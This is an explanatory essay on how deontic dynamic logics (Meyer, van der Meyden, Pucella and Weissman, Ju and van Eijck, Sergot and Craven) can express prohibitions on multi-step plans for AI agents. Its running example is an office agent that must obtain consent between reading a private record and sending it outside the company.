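# Prohibiting multi-step plans in rules for AI agents

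## Rules about actions: the basic terms

A prohibition on a plan forbids a course of action made up of several acts, and it can do so even when each act is allowed on its own. People who deploy AI agents, programs that choose their own next action during a task, have reason to write such rules. Suppose a company's office agent can read a customer's private record (r), send a message outside the company (s) and obtain the customer's consent (c). The company's one rule is that the agent must never send outside after reading a private record unless it obtained consent in between. The agent may read and may send, but it may not read and then send straight away. Read literally, the rule also forbids obtaining consent, then reading, then sending, because the consent came before the reading.

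Deontic logic is the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright, its central early figure, published the founding papers in 1951. Much of the field's standard formalism fits the office rule badly because of what the word "obligatory" applies to.

### What ought to be and what ought to be done

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) distinguishes rules about acts (ought-to-do) from rules about states of affairs (ought-to-be). Its example of the first is "Jimmy must tie his shoelaces." Its example of the second is "It is obligatory that Jimmy's shoelaces are tied," which his mother could satisfy by tying them for him. Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, deals with ought-to-be. Its obligation operator applies to a proposition, and a proposition is obligatory when it is true in every acceptable world, where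 a world is one complete way things could be.

An old proposal reduces the first kind to the second, so that Jane ought to do whatever it ought to be that she does. The philosopher John Horty argued against one form of this proposal in 2001 with a gambling case. An agent has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it, in which case he may win another $5 or lose what he has. The best worlds are the ones where he wins, and he gambles in all of those, so it ought to be that he gambles. The proposal then implies that he ought to gamble, but nobody would say that on this information. Some critics question whether the result carries over to other accounts of "ought to be", and one argues that much the same problem arises where no agent is involved.

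Plans bring in a plainer difficulty, which does not depend on how that dispute ends. It is the matter of order. Describe the office by three facts: the record has been read, consent is on file, a message has gone out. Now compare three courses of action:

- read, obtain consent, send
- read, send, obtain consent
- obtain consent, read, send

All three end with the same three facts true. The first follows the rule and the other two break it, so no requirement on those facts alone at the end can separate the first from the others. One could add a fourth fact, "a message has gone out in breach", and require that it stay false, but this works only if a rule about actions already determines which acts, done when, make that fact true.

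Rules about states are still useful. For example, "No private record may be stored on an outside server" is a sensible rule no matter who put the record there. In *An integrated system for ought-to-be and ought-to-do constraints (extended abstract)*, d'Altan, Meyer and Wieringa argue that the distinction between rules about states and rules about actions matters for at least some kinds of system specification, and that one system can express both without reducing either to the other. But once the language labels violations, the designer has to state how breaking a rule about states relates to breaking a rule about actions. More recent work on this connection includes *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (2023), which studies how the norms on an action relate to the norms on its preconditions and effects.

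### States, acts and transitions

The notation for actions comes from dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt developed in the 1970s for reasoning about computer programs. Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner published the propositional version, PDL, in 1979. Its models are labelled transition systems, which consist of a set of states, a list of the propositions true in each state, and arrows between states, each labelled with the name of an action. An arrow labelled r from one state to another means that doing r in the first state can lead to the second.

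The office agent can be described with three states, named Clear, Exposed and Breach. It starts in Clear, which means it has either read no private records or obtained consent since its last reading. Sending or obtaining consent keeps it in Clear, while reading a private record moves it to Exposed, where it has read a record and not obtained consent since. From Exposed, another reading leaves it there, obtaining consent returns it to Clear, and sending moves it to Breach. The transitions out of Breach depend on whether a leak can be repaired, which the basic definitions don't need to settle.

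The diagram reflects two design choices. First, its states record some of the past, because Clear and Exposed differ in what the agent has done, not in anything a visitor to the office could see. Temporal logic can instead put the condition on the whole history. Second, one consent can cover several earlier readings but no later ones. The rule's wording leaves this open. In the diagram, a new reading after consent leads back to Exposed, so the agent needs consent again before it sends. A company that wanted one consent to cover all later readings would have to add a fourth state.

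The central formula is [α]φ, where α is an action and φ a proposition. It is true in a state when φ holds after every way of doing α from there. For example, if "exposed" names the proposition that holds only in Exposed, then [r]exposed is true in Clear. The dual, ⟨α⟩φ, is true when φ holds after at least one way of doing α; it abbreviates "not [α] not φ". The two forms can differ when an action can turn out in more than one way. One way of doing "read or obtain consent, then send" ends in Breach and the other in Clear. If α is this action and "breach" names the proposition that holds only in Breach, then ⟨α⟩breach is true and [α]breach is false.

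Complex actions come from simpler ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* gives four constructions, each with an equivalence that breaks the complex action down again:

- Sequence, α;β, is α followed by β. [α;β]φ is equivalent to [α][β]φ: after every way of doing α, every way of doing β leads to φ.
- Choice, α∪β, is one or the other, with nothing said about which. [α∪β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ and [β]φ together.
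- A test, φ?, lets the agent proceed if φ is true and stops it otherwise. [φ?]ψ is equivalent to "if φ then ψ".
- Repetition, α*, is α done any finite number of times, including none. [α*]φ is equivalent to φ together with [α][α*]φ.

Tests let us write conditional plans. "If exposed, obtain consent and send; otherwise just send" becomes (exposed?;c;s)∪(not-exposed?;s). Only one of the two tests can succeed in any state, so the state determines which branch the agent follows. This plan never reaches Breach if it starts in Clear or Exposed.

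The usual PDL has no construction for doing two things at once. The computer scientist John-Jules Meyer added one when he adapted the logic to norms in 1988, and his *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019) reviews the resulting system, PDeL. There, a single step is a non-empty set of basic acts that the agent performs together, and α&β is the joint performance of α and β. A basic act such as s therefore covers every step that includes s, whatever else the agent does in that step. In the office example, the three circles don't settle whether consent counts as coming "in between" if it arrives in the same step in which the message leaves, so someone has to decide and draw the extra arrow. Meyer also writes + for choice where the PDL literature writes ∪. Because his account of action is more elaborate, the equivalence for choice holds in PDeL only for actions that meet certain conditions.

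### Violation and the three notions

So far nothing in the notation is about norms. The link comes from an idea of Alan Ross Anderson's in the 1950s. Anderson took ordinary modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and added a single constant for a bad state of affairs, at first read as "the sanction has been invoked" or as liability to a sanction. Call it V. That p is obligatory then means that, necessarily, if p fails, V holds:

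O(p) = □(not p → V)

"p is forbidden" means that, necessarily, if p holds, V holds, where V means that there is a violation. Anderson needed one further axiom, that V is not necessary, meaning that it is possible to have no violation.

Stig Kanger independently developed nearly the same approach with an opposite constant, which means "all normative demands are met". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* trace his version to a typescript that circulated in 1950, and Leibniz had anticipated the approach much earlier.

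It is doubtful whether this explains what an obligation is. If V means "some obligation has been broken", the definition of obligation is circular. If V means liability to punishment, the circularity is less obvious, but the definition then assumes that every unmet obligation carries such a liability, which may well be false. V can still be used formally without settling this question. An engineer can treat it as a flag that somebody has decided to set in certain states. In the office diagram, V is true in Breach and false in the other two states.

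Meyer gives two motives for moving the idea from modal logic to dynamic logic. Anderson's reduction had unwelcome theorems, the so-called paradoxes of deontic logic. It yields, for instance, that if a letter ought to be mailed, then it ought to be mailed or burned. And much of the early literature, von Wright and Anderson included, applied its operators to propositions while choosing examples about acts. Meyer's definitions make the acts explicit:

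- Prohibition: F(α) = [α]V. Every way of doing α ends in a violation.
- Obligation: O(α) = F(not-α). It is forbidden not to do α.
- Permission: P(α) = not F(α). Some way of doing α ends without a violation.

The change did not fully solve the earlier problems, since Meyer's system has a counterpart of the mailed-or-burned theorem for choices between actions. But it did add time. Anderson's V is tested in the same world as p, whereas Meyer's V is tested after α, so a plan can be judged by its outcome.

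These definitions give the intended results for the office rule. In Clear, none of [r]V, [s]V and [c]V is true, so the agent may do any of the three actions. But [r;s]V is true, because reading leads to Exposed and sending from there leads to Breach, so F(r;s) holds in Clear. F(c;r;s), the case where consent comes too early, also holds there, while r;c;s ends in Clear and is permitted. In Exposed, F(s) holds by itself. Sending is therefore permitted in Clear but forbidden in Exposed, because a deontic formula is always true or false at a state.

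F(r;s) covers only the shortest case of the rule, reading and then sending. If the agent has a fourth act that leaves the state unchanged, such as saving a draft, the rule also forbids reading, saving any number of drafts, and then sending. Repetition can cover all these cases in one formula.

Meyer's definition forbids a plan only if every execution of it is a breach, so it permits some plans that a rule-writer may not expect it to. The plan "read or obtain consent, then send" has two executions, and only one is a breach, so the plan is not forbidden and is therefore permitted. This is weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition. A company that cares about leaks will usually want strong permission, which requires every way of doing α to be acceptable, or [α]not-V. The plan fails that test because one of its executions is a breach. Plans like this one, which are neither forbidden nor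 strongly permitted, can go well or badly. Calling them "permitted" without specifying weak or strong permission doesn't distinguish them from plans that are always acceptable.

Weak permission also leaves no gaps, since the rule permits whatever it does not forbid. Real bodies of rules often do have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of storing a person's search data on a website, which the law may not have addressed before anyone legislated on it. To represent such gaps, a logic must be able to express what a body of rules explicitly provides, and F and P cannot express this.

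An action can also count as forbidden merely because it is impossible. In ordinary dynamic logic, [α]φ is true for any φ in a state where α cannot be done, because there is no execution of α after which φ could be false. An agent with no access to the mail server would therefore count as forbidden to send mail. Meyer's models avoid this for single steps by giving every step an outcome in every state. Anyone drawing a model by hand has to check that it does the same.

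The three definitions by themselves also allow a situation in which every available action leads to V. Both α and not-α are then forbidden, which makes α obligatory and forbidden at once. Anderson's extra axiom guaranteed that there is some way to meet all demands. Whoever writes rules for an agent has to provide that guarantee separately.

Of the three notions, only obligation needs not-α, and its definition is incomplete because logicians disagree about what it means not to carry out an action. Meyer calls action negation "by no means a trivial matter". The office rule as the company worded it doesn't need not-α, because forbidding r;s takes only [α] and V. A company that instead imposed a duty to read, then obtain consent, then send would first have to know which courses of action count as failing to do so.

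## Prohibiting a sequence, a choice or a conditional plan

A prohibition needs only [α] and V, so the equivalences of dynamic logic already fix how it behaves for complex actions. F(α) is short for [α]V. Putting V in the place of φ in those equivalences gives one theorem each for sequence, choice and condition:

- Sequence: F(α;β) = [α;β]V = [α][β]V = [α]F(β).
- Choice: F(α∪β) = [α∪β]V = [α]V and [β]V = F(α) and F(β).
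- Condition: F(if φ then α else β) = [φ?;α]V and [not-φ?;β]V = (φ implies F(α)) and (not-φ implies F(β)).

Here "=" means that the two sides are true in the same states. The proofs are one line long, but some of the verdicts are not what a rule-writer expects. For simplicity, the examples from here on assume that no act repairs a leak, so an agent in Breach stays there whatever it does.

### Sequences and the steps in between

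As Meyer explains the first theorem, a sequence is forbidden exactly when doing its first action makes the second one forbidden. The prohibition on r;s therefore restricts nothing until the agent has read a record, and then it prohibits a single act, s. Longer plans reduce in the same way, one act at a time: F(c;r;s) = [c][r]F(s).

The theorem also explains why the office diagram needs two states for an agent that has not yet leaked anything. F(s) must be false before the agent reads and true afterward, so reading must lead to a different state. If a developer merged Clear and Exposed, F(r;s) and F(s) would be the same condition, and the company could not forbid the sequence without forbidding every message.

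F(r;s) is still weaker than the company's rule, because in Meyer's semantics a basic act determines only the next step. If x is the harmless act of saving a draft, F(r;s) implies nothing about whether r;x;s is prohibited.

Whether r;x;s is forbidden then depends on how someone drew the diagram. In the office diagram, x leaves the agent in Exposed, so F(r;x;s) is true. But suppose a developer misunderstood Exposed and used it to record only that the last act was a reading. Saving a draft would then lead back to Clear. The faulty diagram would still pass a test that F(r;s) is true in Clear, but the agent could leak any record by saving a draft first.

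Adding repetition to the prohibition closes this gap. Let d be "any act but c", which with these four acts is r∪s∪x. The company wants F(r;d*;s), which the sequence theorem turns into [r][d*]F(s). This means that after a reading, sending stays forbidden as long as the agent does not obtain consent. Since d* allows zero repetitions of d, the formula also covers r;s. The developer's faulty diagram does not satisfy the formula, because r followed by x leads to a state where F(s) is false.

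The formula can be checked by induction, without going through one draft, two drafts, three drafts and so on. Pucella and Weissman's *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* includes an induction principle among its axioms of dynamic logic. If φ holds now, and if after any number of rounds of α one more round preserves φ, then φ holds after any number of rounds. Here φ is F(s) and α is d. F(s) is true in Exposed; r and x keep the agent there, and s moves it to Breach, where F(s) is permanently true. So F(s) always stays true, and F(r;d*;s) holds in Clear.

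This last step used the assumption that nothing repairs a leak. If some act led from Breach back to Clear, an agent could read, send, repair the leak and send again, and it would finish in Clear with V false. That would make F(r;d*;s) false in a diagram that implements the rule correctly. Taking s out of the repeated part avoids this problem and loses nothing, because no message comes between a reading and the first message after it.

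The formula applies only to plans that begin with a reading, so to keep it in force through a whole task, the company has to require it in every state the agent can reach. This is written [U*]F(r;d*;s), or equivalently F(U*;r;d*;s), where U means "any act at all". If the agent can do several things in one step, defining d as r∪s∪x no longer excludes consent, because r also covers a step in which the agent reads and obtains consent together. d then has to be not-c, meaning any step that does not include c.

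The operators that Meyer reviews do not include repetition. Broersen, Wieringa and Meyer supply a logic for regular actions, which are built from sequence, choice and repetition, in *A Fixed-point Characterization of a Deontic Logic of Regular Action*. They characterise the deontic notions by formulas of the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can express unbounded repetition. The formulas closely follow the structure of deterministic finite automata, machines that track a course of action with a fixed number of states, as the office diagram does.

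### Choice and mixed plans

F((r∪c);s) expands to [r]F(s) and [c]F(s) by the choice theorem. The second is false in Clear, so "read or obtain consent, then send" is weakly permitted there. A plan is mixed when some ways of doing it lead to a violation and others do not.

Adding a harmless alternative to any forbidden plan makes the plan mixed. "Read and send, or else save a draft" is not forbidden in Clear, because saving a draft is not forbidden. Stated in terms of permission, this feature of the logic is a form of Ross's paradox, in which P(α) implies P(α∪β) for any β.

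This is less of a loophole than it looks, because the bad branch is still forbidden. P((r∪c);s) and F(r;s) are both true in Clear, so an agent that follows the mixed plan by reading and sending has done something forbidden. Meyer remarks that the choice in his system should be read as imposed rather than free, so the permission does not let the agent pick the branch. A monitor that checks each act against F will stop the agent in Exposed, but a gate that approves whole plans whenever F is false will let the mixed plan through, and the agent may then leak the record if nothing checks it again.

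For joint performance, it is a theorem that if F(α) or F(β) holds, so does F(α&β), because every way of doing both actions is a way of doing each. The converse fails. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a law that forbids drinking while driving. A rule of that kind need not forbid either drinking or driving on its own.

In Meyer's system, the theorems for choice and joint action also require, roughly, that α and β take the same number of steps. If α takes one step and β takes two, a violation after α may be gone by the time β ends, so F(α) does not guarantee F(α&β). Equal length is not always enough, because the choice between an act and its negation covers every possible next step and so specifies nothing. The system then tests V immediately, before the agent has done anything.

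### Free-choice permission

A company that wants a gate for whole plans needs strong permission, [α]not-V. Like prohibition, strong permission distributes over choice, so a choice is strongly permitted exactly when both branches are. Logicians call this free-choice permission, because an agent told that it may do α or β may pick either. *Obligation, Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* derives the principle from what it calls the open reading, on which permission to bring something about covers every way of bringing it about. If every way of achieving A or B is permitted, then every way of achieving A is permitted.

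The need for both notions in legal information systems led van der Meyden, in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, to build a logic that has free-choice permission alongside mere lack of prohibition. Pucella and Weissman restate it as the basis of their own. It has no V. Instead each single transition is either permitted or forbidden, and a run is permitted if all its transitions are. (This choice also matters for violations in the middle of a plan.) The two operators are:

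- Perm(α)φ: some permitted run of α leads to a state where φ is true.
- FreePerm(α)φ: every run of α that leads to a state where φ is true is permitted.

In their example, Alice wants a file that she can either download from the network, which the policy forbids, or copy from a disk, which the policy permits. Perm(download∪copy)haveFile is true because there is a legitimate way to get the file, but the formula doesn't specify which way that is. FreePerm(download∪copy)haveFile is false. The corresponding formulas for the office plan have the same truth values once the one arrow from Exposed to Breach is marked as forbidden.

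For a sequence, the weak operator can again be applied one action at a time, so Perm(α;β)φ is equivalent to Perm(α)Perm(β)φ. The strong operator requires that every run of α from which β can still reach φ be permitted, and that β be freely permitted with respect to φ after every run of α. Pucella and Weissman also warn against treating permission for one transition as permission for a longer route between the same endpoints. A rule that lets Alice go from school to home in one step may cover cycling or taking a taxi, but not stopping at the docks for beer on the way.

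Krister Segerberg's deontic action logic, DAL, treats mixed plans still more symmetrically. Areces and colleagues restate it in algebraic form. A model is a set of realizations, which are particular ways of acting, with two subsets that do not overlap, one of permitted realizations and one of forbidden ones. P(α) is true when every realization of α is in the permitted set, and F(α) is true when every realization is in the forbidden set. Both operators therefore distribute over choice in the same way:

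- P(α or β) is equivalent to P(α) and P(β).
- F(α or β) is equivalent to F(α) and F(β).

Only the impossible action, which has no realizations, is both permitted and forbidden. A mixed choice is neither.

DAL has choice, joint performance and complement but no sequence, so applying it to the office example means treating each whole course of action as a realization. "Read, then send" goes into the forbidden set and "obtain consent, then send" into the permitted set. A plan that leaves the choice between them open has one realization in each set, so it is neither permitted (P) nor forbidden (F). In Meyer's definitions P is simply the negation of F, but in DAL it is not.

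The two sets need not cover everything, so P and F can also both fail because the rules neither allow nor forbid some realization. The failure of both formulas doesn't show whether this has happened or the plan is mixed. Narrower descriptions can show that a plan is mixed, if F holds of one branch and P of the other. Castro and Maibaum (2014), in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, point out that the language of DAL cannot capture the requirement that every event be either allowed or forbidden. They attribute this to the absence of smallest actions in Segerberg's logic. Their own logic has a finite list of basic acts, so every action divides into smallest ones that happen in exactly one way. For these, weak permission implies strong permission, so no mixture can arise.

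Free choice has its own drawback. If every way of doing α is acceptable, then so is every way of doing α together with something else. In Meyer's example, permission to fire a gun would include permission to fire it while aiming at the president. In the office, suppose the agent can save a draft and send a message in one step. Then in Exposed even saving a draft is not strongly permitted, because one way of doing so also leaks the record. In the 1990s, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa proposed to fix this by stating a context, the set of acts under consideration. Saving a draft is strongly permitted in a context that leaves out sending. Such side effects help explain why free choice remains disputed. *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics* adopts definitions that yield the principle, and a reviewer of that work describes the principle as controversial.

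The words "weak" and "strong" also have a legal sense. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), weak permission is again the absence of a prohibition, but strong permission is an explicit grant. A grant can make an exception to an existing prohibition or block a future one, and it makes sense even where no prohibition exists. A strong permission in this sense need not cover every way of acting.

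Suppose the company's handbook expressly allows the agent to "read or obtain consent, then send". Under unrestricted free choice, this would expressly permit the agent to read and then send, which the company's own rule prohibits. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) proposes a guarded principle, on which an express permission of a disjunction passes to one of the disjuncts only if that disjunct is also weakly permitted (not prohibited). If this principle is applied to plans, the handbook expressly permits the agent to obtain consent and then send, but gives no express permission to read and then send.

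### A stricter prohibition

Instead of changing permission, a company can change prohibition and forbid a plan as soon as any way of doing it violates. Write this as F′(α) = ⟨α⟩V. It is the exact negation of strong permission, so F′ and strong permission together leave no plan undecided. Its theorems replace "every" with "some": F′(α;β) = ⟨α⟩F′(β), and F′(α∪β) = F′(α) or F′(β). For plans that start in Clear, the four tests give:

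| Plan | F: every way violates | Weak permission: some way is clean | Strong permission: every way is clean | F′: some way violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r;s | yes | no | no | yes |
| c;s | no | yes | yes | no |
| (r∪c);s | no | yes | no | yes |

A plan that F′ forbids remains forbidden when a harmless alternative is added. But forbidding a plan under F′ does not forbid each of its parts. F′ forbids "read or obtain consent, then send" but not "obtain consent, then send", so the agent can comply by choosing the second branch before it starts. F′ forbids starting the plan with the bad branch still open, which is reasonable for an agent that can choose its branch in advance.

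The demand is much less reasonable when chance determines the outcome. Suppose one message in ten thousand goes to the wrong address, and the company counts that as a violation. The diagram then has a second arrow for s, from Clear to Breach, so F′(s) is true in Clear and F′ now forbids every plan that includes a message. Dynamic logic does not distinguish a choice that the plan leaves to the agent from an outcome that the agent cannot control, because it treats both as different ways of carrying out the action. A rule-writer who wants to be strict about choices and tolerant of chance outcomes has to mark the difference in the model.

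F implies F′ for any plan that the agent can carry out. If a plan has no executions, however, F is true of it and F′ is false.

### Conditional plans and standing policies

The condition theorem gives sensible results for a single execution. For example, the careless plan "if exposed, just send; otherwise obtain consent and then send" is forbidden in Exposed, where the first branch applies and F(s) is true. It is not forbidden in Clear, where the second branch applies and F(c;s) is false. The plan's only execution from Clear is c;s, which is clean, so the plan has strong permission there and the stricter test F′ is also false of it. No execution from Clear can enter the branch that contains the dangerous instruction.

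Whether the plan "if exposed, send" is forbidden in Clear depends on how someone writes it. Written as exposed?;s, with no alternative, it has no execution in Clear because the test fails. F is then true because there is no counterexample, and so, absurdly, is strong permission. People usually mean "if exposed, send; otherwise do nothing". In that version, the agent's only execution in Clear is to do nothing. V is false afterwards, so the plan is not forbidden.

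F(φ?;α) is equivalent to "φ implies F(α)", so prohibiting the conditional plan amounts to prohibiting α when φ holds. Moving the condition inside F makes no difference because dynamic logic evaluates a test at the start of a plan in the present state. Logics whose operators apply to propositions can distinguish the two positions. Areces and colleagues mention the requirement not to be intoxicated behind the wheel, where one can put the condition outside the obligation (if John is at the wheel, he ought not to be intoxicated) or inside it (it ought to be that, if he is at the wheel, he is not intoxicated), and the resulting formulas have different consequences.

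Conditions later in a plan behave differently, because the agent may not know in advance which branch it will take. Consider "read the record; if it is sensitive, obtain consent; then send". The company's rule makes no exception for records that are not sensitive, so the plan leaks whenever the record turns out to be one of those. With p for "the record is sensitive", the prohibition on the plan unfolds to:

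[r]((p implies F(c;s)) and (not-p implies F(s)))

If the reading can have either result, this is false in Clear, because a sensitive record leads to a clean execution. F permits the plan, but F′ forbids it. The agent cannot satisfy F′ by choosing the good branch beforehand, because the branch depends on the record. It has to rewrite the plan to obtain consent in both cases.

None of this yet forbids the careless plan as a standing policy, one that the agent keeps and runs whenever a request comes in. For that, the test has to look beyond the present state to all the states in which the agent might run the policy. Let π be the policy. A workable definition is that π is forbidden as a policy when

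⟨U*⟩(not-V and ⟨π⟩V)

is true: the agent can get to some state with no violation from which some run of π ends in one. The condition not-V is necessary. Without it every policy that can be run would be forbidden, since Breach is reachable from Clear and any run that starts in Breach ends there.

The careless policy now fails because the agent can read a record in Clear, which takes it to Exposed without a violation, and then send, as the policy requires. The careful policy, which obtains consent if exposed and otherwise just sends, passes because it ends in Clear from both states. "Always just send" fails, even though sending is permitted in Clear. Policies that pass are also safe to repeat. If every run from a reachable state without a violation ends without one, then by induction so does any number of consecutive runs.

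How strict this test is depends on what U includes. Suppose the policy is "obtain consent, unless the account manager is on leave". The agent's own acts never send the manager on leave, so if U covers only those acts and the manager is at work today, the test misses the bad branch. So U also has to include what other people and systems can do. A more cautious company can drop reachability and require that "not-V implies [π]not-V" hold in every state of the model, which is what Pucella and Weissman mean by a formula being valid in a model. That also rules out policies whose bad branch depends on a condition that will never occur.

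The two kinds of prohibition need different enforcement. A monitor that watches the agent's acts can enforce F(r;d*;s), because every breach is a message sent from Exposed. It cannot enforce a prohibition on a policy, because the agent's acts don't reveal the branches it has not taken. Someone has to inspect the policy before the condition comes true, together with a model of the states in which it might run. For finite models and prohibitions written in their logic, Pucella and Weissman prove that a program can check a formula in time polynomial in the size of the model, the policy set and the formula. Getting the agent's policy in a form that such a program can read is harder.

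## Where in a plan the violation falls

Meyer's definition, F(α) = [α]V, checks for a violation, V, only at the end of the plan. That is enough if no later act can make V false again. Otherwise, a plan can break a rule midway and still not count as forbidden.

### Judging a plan by its final state

Meyer credits this objection to van der Meyden. The standard example needs three states. In Before, the president is alive. Killing him leads to At Large, where V is true. Surrendering to the police leads from there to In Custody, where V is false because the killer has given himself up. The definitions then give:

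- [kill]V is true in Before, so F(kill) holds there.
- [surrender]V is false in At Large, so surrendering is permitted there.
- [kill;surrender]V = [kill][surrender]V is false in Before, so F(kill;surrender) fails and P(kill;surrender) holds.

In Meyer's system, ⟨α⟩P(β) implies P(α;β), which Meyer describes as the end justifying the means. The two acts need not be related. If it is permitted to open a door after killing the president, then it is permitted to kill him and then open the door.

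In *To Do Something Else*, Ju and van Eijck add a milder case, in which smoking in a room is forbidden but smoking there and then leaving may be permitted. They also object that the system can oblige someone to rescue the injured and then call an ambulance without obliging them to rescue the injured. This objection looks mistaken, because Meyer lists O(α;β) as equivalent to O(α) together with [α]O(β), so a duty to do both includes a duty to do the first.

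Suppose the office agent has a fifth act, u, which unsends a message by having the recipient's mail server delete it. Doing u in Breach leads back to Exposed, because the agent has still read the record and still lacks consent. The plan r;s;u therefore runs from Clear through Exposed and Breach to Exposed, where V is false. So F(r;s;u) is false in Clear, even though the record sat in an outsider's mailbox for a while and the outsider may have copied it.

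The plan passes even the stricter tests from the previous section. Its only execution ends without a violation, so the plan has strong permission and F′ does not forbid it. It also passes as a standing policy. Only a monitor that checks each act would stop the message.

F(α) does imply F(α;β) if V stays true forever once it is true, so one could redraw the diagram to keep V true in custody and after the agent has unsent a leak. But every act after the first violation would then be forbidden, including surrendering and unsending, so the prohibitions would give the agent no further guidance.

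Meyer does not want F(α) to imply F(α;β) in general, because he thinks whether the violation lasts depends on β. He also reports that the implication is a theorem in a simplified version of his logic, and that if one adds a counterpart of the standard axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, it follows that no possible action is forbidden. To see why, suppose F(α) holds. Then F(α;β) and F(α;not-β) hold too, so by the sequence theorem, F(α;β) = [α]F(β), both β and not-β are forbidden after α. The axiom rules this out, so α can have no outcome. A logic that keeps the axiom and makes violations last therefore has to give up part of the sequence theorem.

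### Bad transitions

Van der Meyden's logic avoids the problem because it marks transitions, rather than states, as permitted or forbidden. Pucella and Weissman call permitted transitions green and forbidden ones red, and a run with any red step is red. A plan can then count as forbidden when it has no green run, which means Perm(α)true is false. Here "true" is a formula that holds in every state.

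In the office example, the company colours only the arrow from Exposed to Breach red. The plan r;s;u uses that arrow, so it is forbidden in Clear. Unsending is still permitted in Breach because its arrow is green. Similarly, the killer may surrender after the killing, although killing and then surrendering is forbidden as a plan.

It is now a theorem that a violation persists. Any green run of α;β starts with a green run of α, so if α has no green run, neither does α;β. One direction of the sequence theorem still holds, namely that if β is forbidden after every run of α, then α;β is forbidden. The converse fails, because r;s;u is forbidden in Clear while u is permitted after r;s.

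Pucella and Weissman also add operators that recolour arrows within a formula. Revoke(exposed, breach)φ means that φ holds once every single transition from an "exposed" state to a "breach" state is red. In Clear,

Revoke(exposed, breach) not Perm(r;s;u)true

is true however the company had coloured the arrows before. The company can therefore check that a proposed ban covers repaired leaks before it adopts the ban.

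A transition in their models is a pair of states, so two acts with the same start and end states have the same colour. Suppose a developer builds a tool that sends a message and deletes it a minute later. In the state Exposed, using the tool and saving a draft both lead back to Exposed, so the company can't make one red without making the other red too, unless it adds a state.

In *Multi-level permission*, Csirmaz extends van der Meyden's two colours to any number of levels, and his models do not have this restriction. Each elementary transition consists of a source, a destination and a level, so two acts between the same states can have different levels. A sequence gets the level of its worst step (or, if the levels are not all comparable, their greatest lower bound), so a later good deed can never raise the level of a plan. The drawback is that r;s and r;s;u get the same level if unsending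 is not itself wrong, so the ranking gives the agent no reason to repair the leak.

### Passing through a bad state

Ju and van Eijck keep the mark on states but check for it at every state the plan passes through. They interpret an action as a set of traces. A trace is a sequence of states w0…wn in which a basic act leads from each state to the next. For a sequence α;β, they join each trace of α to each trace of β that starts where it ends. For a choice, they take the traces of both branches. The only trace of r;s;u from Clear is Clear, Exposed, Breach, Exposed. Ordinary dynamic logic keeps only the first and last of these states, so it leaves out Breach.

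Their process modality, written ‖α‖φ, means that however the agent does α, φ is true at some point along the way. A plan is forbidden when ‖α‖V is true. In full:

F(α) is true at w if and only if, in every trace w0…wn of α that starts at w, V is true at at least one of w1…wn.

Permission is the negation of this, so a plan is permitted when at least one of its traces has V false at every point after the start. The plan r;s;u is forbidden in Clear because V is true at w2. The company needs a log of the intermediate states to check this, but it can check [α]V with a snapshot of the office afterwards.

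The starting state does not count, since i begins at 1. If it did, everything an agent might do in a bad state would be forbidden, and it would also be obligatory, because an action is obligatory when every alternative to it is forbidden (Ju and van Eijck offer two accounts of what counts as an alternative). With the starting state excluded, an agent in Breach may unsend the message, because the only later state on that trace is Exposed.

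F(α) implies F(α;β) on this definition, because every trace of α;β begins with a trace of α, and that part already contains a bad state. Yet β may be permitted once α is over. For a single act a, the sequence theorem becomes:

F(a;β) = [a](V or F(β))

The plan a;β is forbidden when every way of doing a leads either directly to a violation or to a state where β is forbidden. Meyer's version omits the first case. This difference doesn't affect choices. For example, "read or obtain consent, then send" still has one clean trace from Clear, so it is not forbidden.

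A problem with the process reading is that it can forbid repairs that take more than one act. Suppose the agent has to look up a message's number before it can unsend the message. Looking it up leads from Breach to a state, Located, where the leak remains and V is still true. The trace of the repair is Breach, Located, Exposed, so the process reading forbids it. If no single act repairs the leak, the process reading forbids every act the agent can take in Breach.

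Ju and van Eijck call states like this awkward and admit that almost nothing is allowed in them. They suggest, as future work, ranking states as better or worse instead of dividing them into good and bad. Meyer's original definition allows the repair because it ends in a good state. Van der Meyden's also allows it if the company colours both arrows of the repair green.

The process reading does not catch the tool that sends and deletes in one act, because a trace includes only the states before and after each basic act. When this tool runs in Exposed, its trace is Exposed, Exposed. Whether the reading catches a temporary violation therefore depends on how finely the developer has divided the agent's work into acts.

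### Red and green states and transitions

Sergot and Craven colour both states and transitions green or red. *A unified logical framework* builds on their coloured transition systems. The colours must satisfy one constraint, called green-green-green, which requires every green transition from a green state to lead to a green state. Equivalently, any transition from a green state to a red one must be red.

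If the company makes Breach and Located red and the other states green, the constraint forces the arrow from Exposed to Breach to be red. The company remains free to colour the other arrows, which lets it handle the cases that caused trouble above:

- Looking up the message's number leads from a red state to a red state, and its arrow can be green.
- Sending a second private record from Breach also leads from red to red, and its arrow can be red.
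- The tool that sends and deletes leads from green to green, and its arrow can be red.

Van der Meyden's rule turns the colours of single arrows into a verdict on a whole plan by treating a run as a violation if any of its steps is red. For plans that start in a green state, this rule is at least as strict as the process reading. Under the constraint, a run that starts in a green state and takes only green steps never reaches a red state. So if every run of the plan passes through a red state, every run contains a red step. This guarantee does not hold for plans that start in a red state, such as the two-step repair, where the two verdicts differ.

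Using both sets of colours is more work for whoever writes the model. The company has to classify the states, as it would with V alone, and also every arrow that the constraint leaves open.

### When a later act should cancel a violation

Sometimes a later act should cancel the violation. Suppose a debt is due on the first of the month. If the debtor waits past that date, he enters the state Overdue, where V is true. If he then pays, he moves to Settled, where V is false, so the final-state reading doesn't forbid "wait, then pay". This is the right result for a creditor who charges interest and then closes the account, but a creditor deciding whether to lend to him again will want to know that he paid late.

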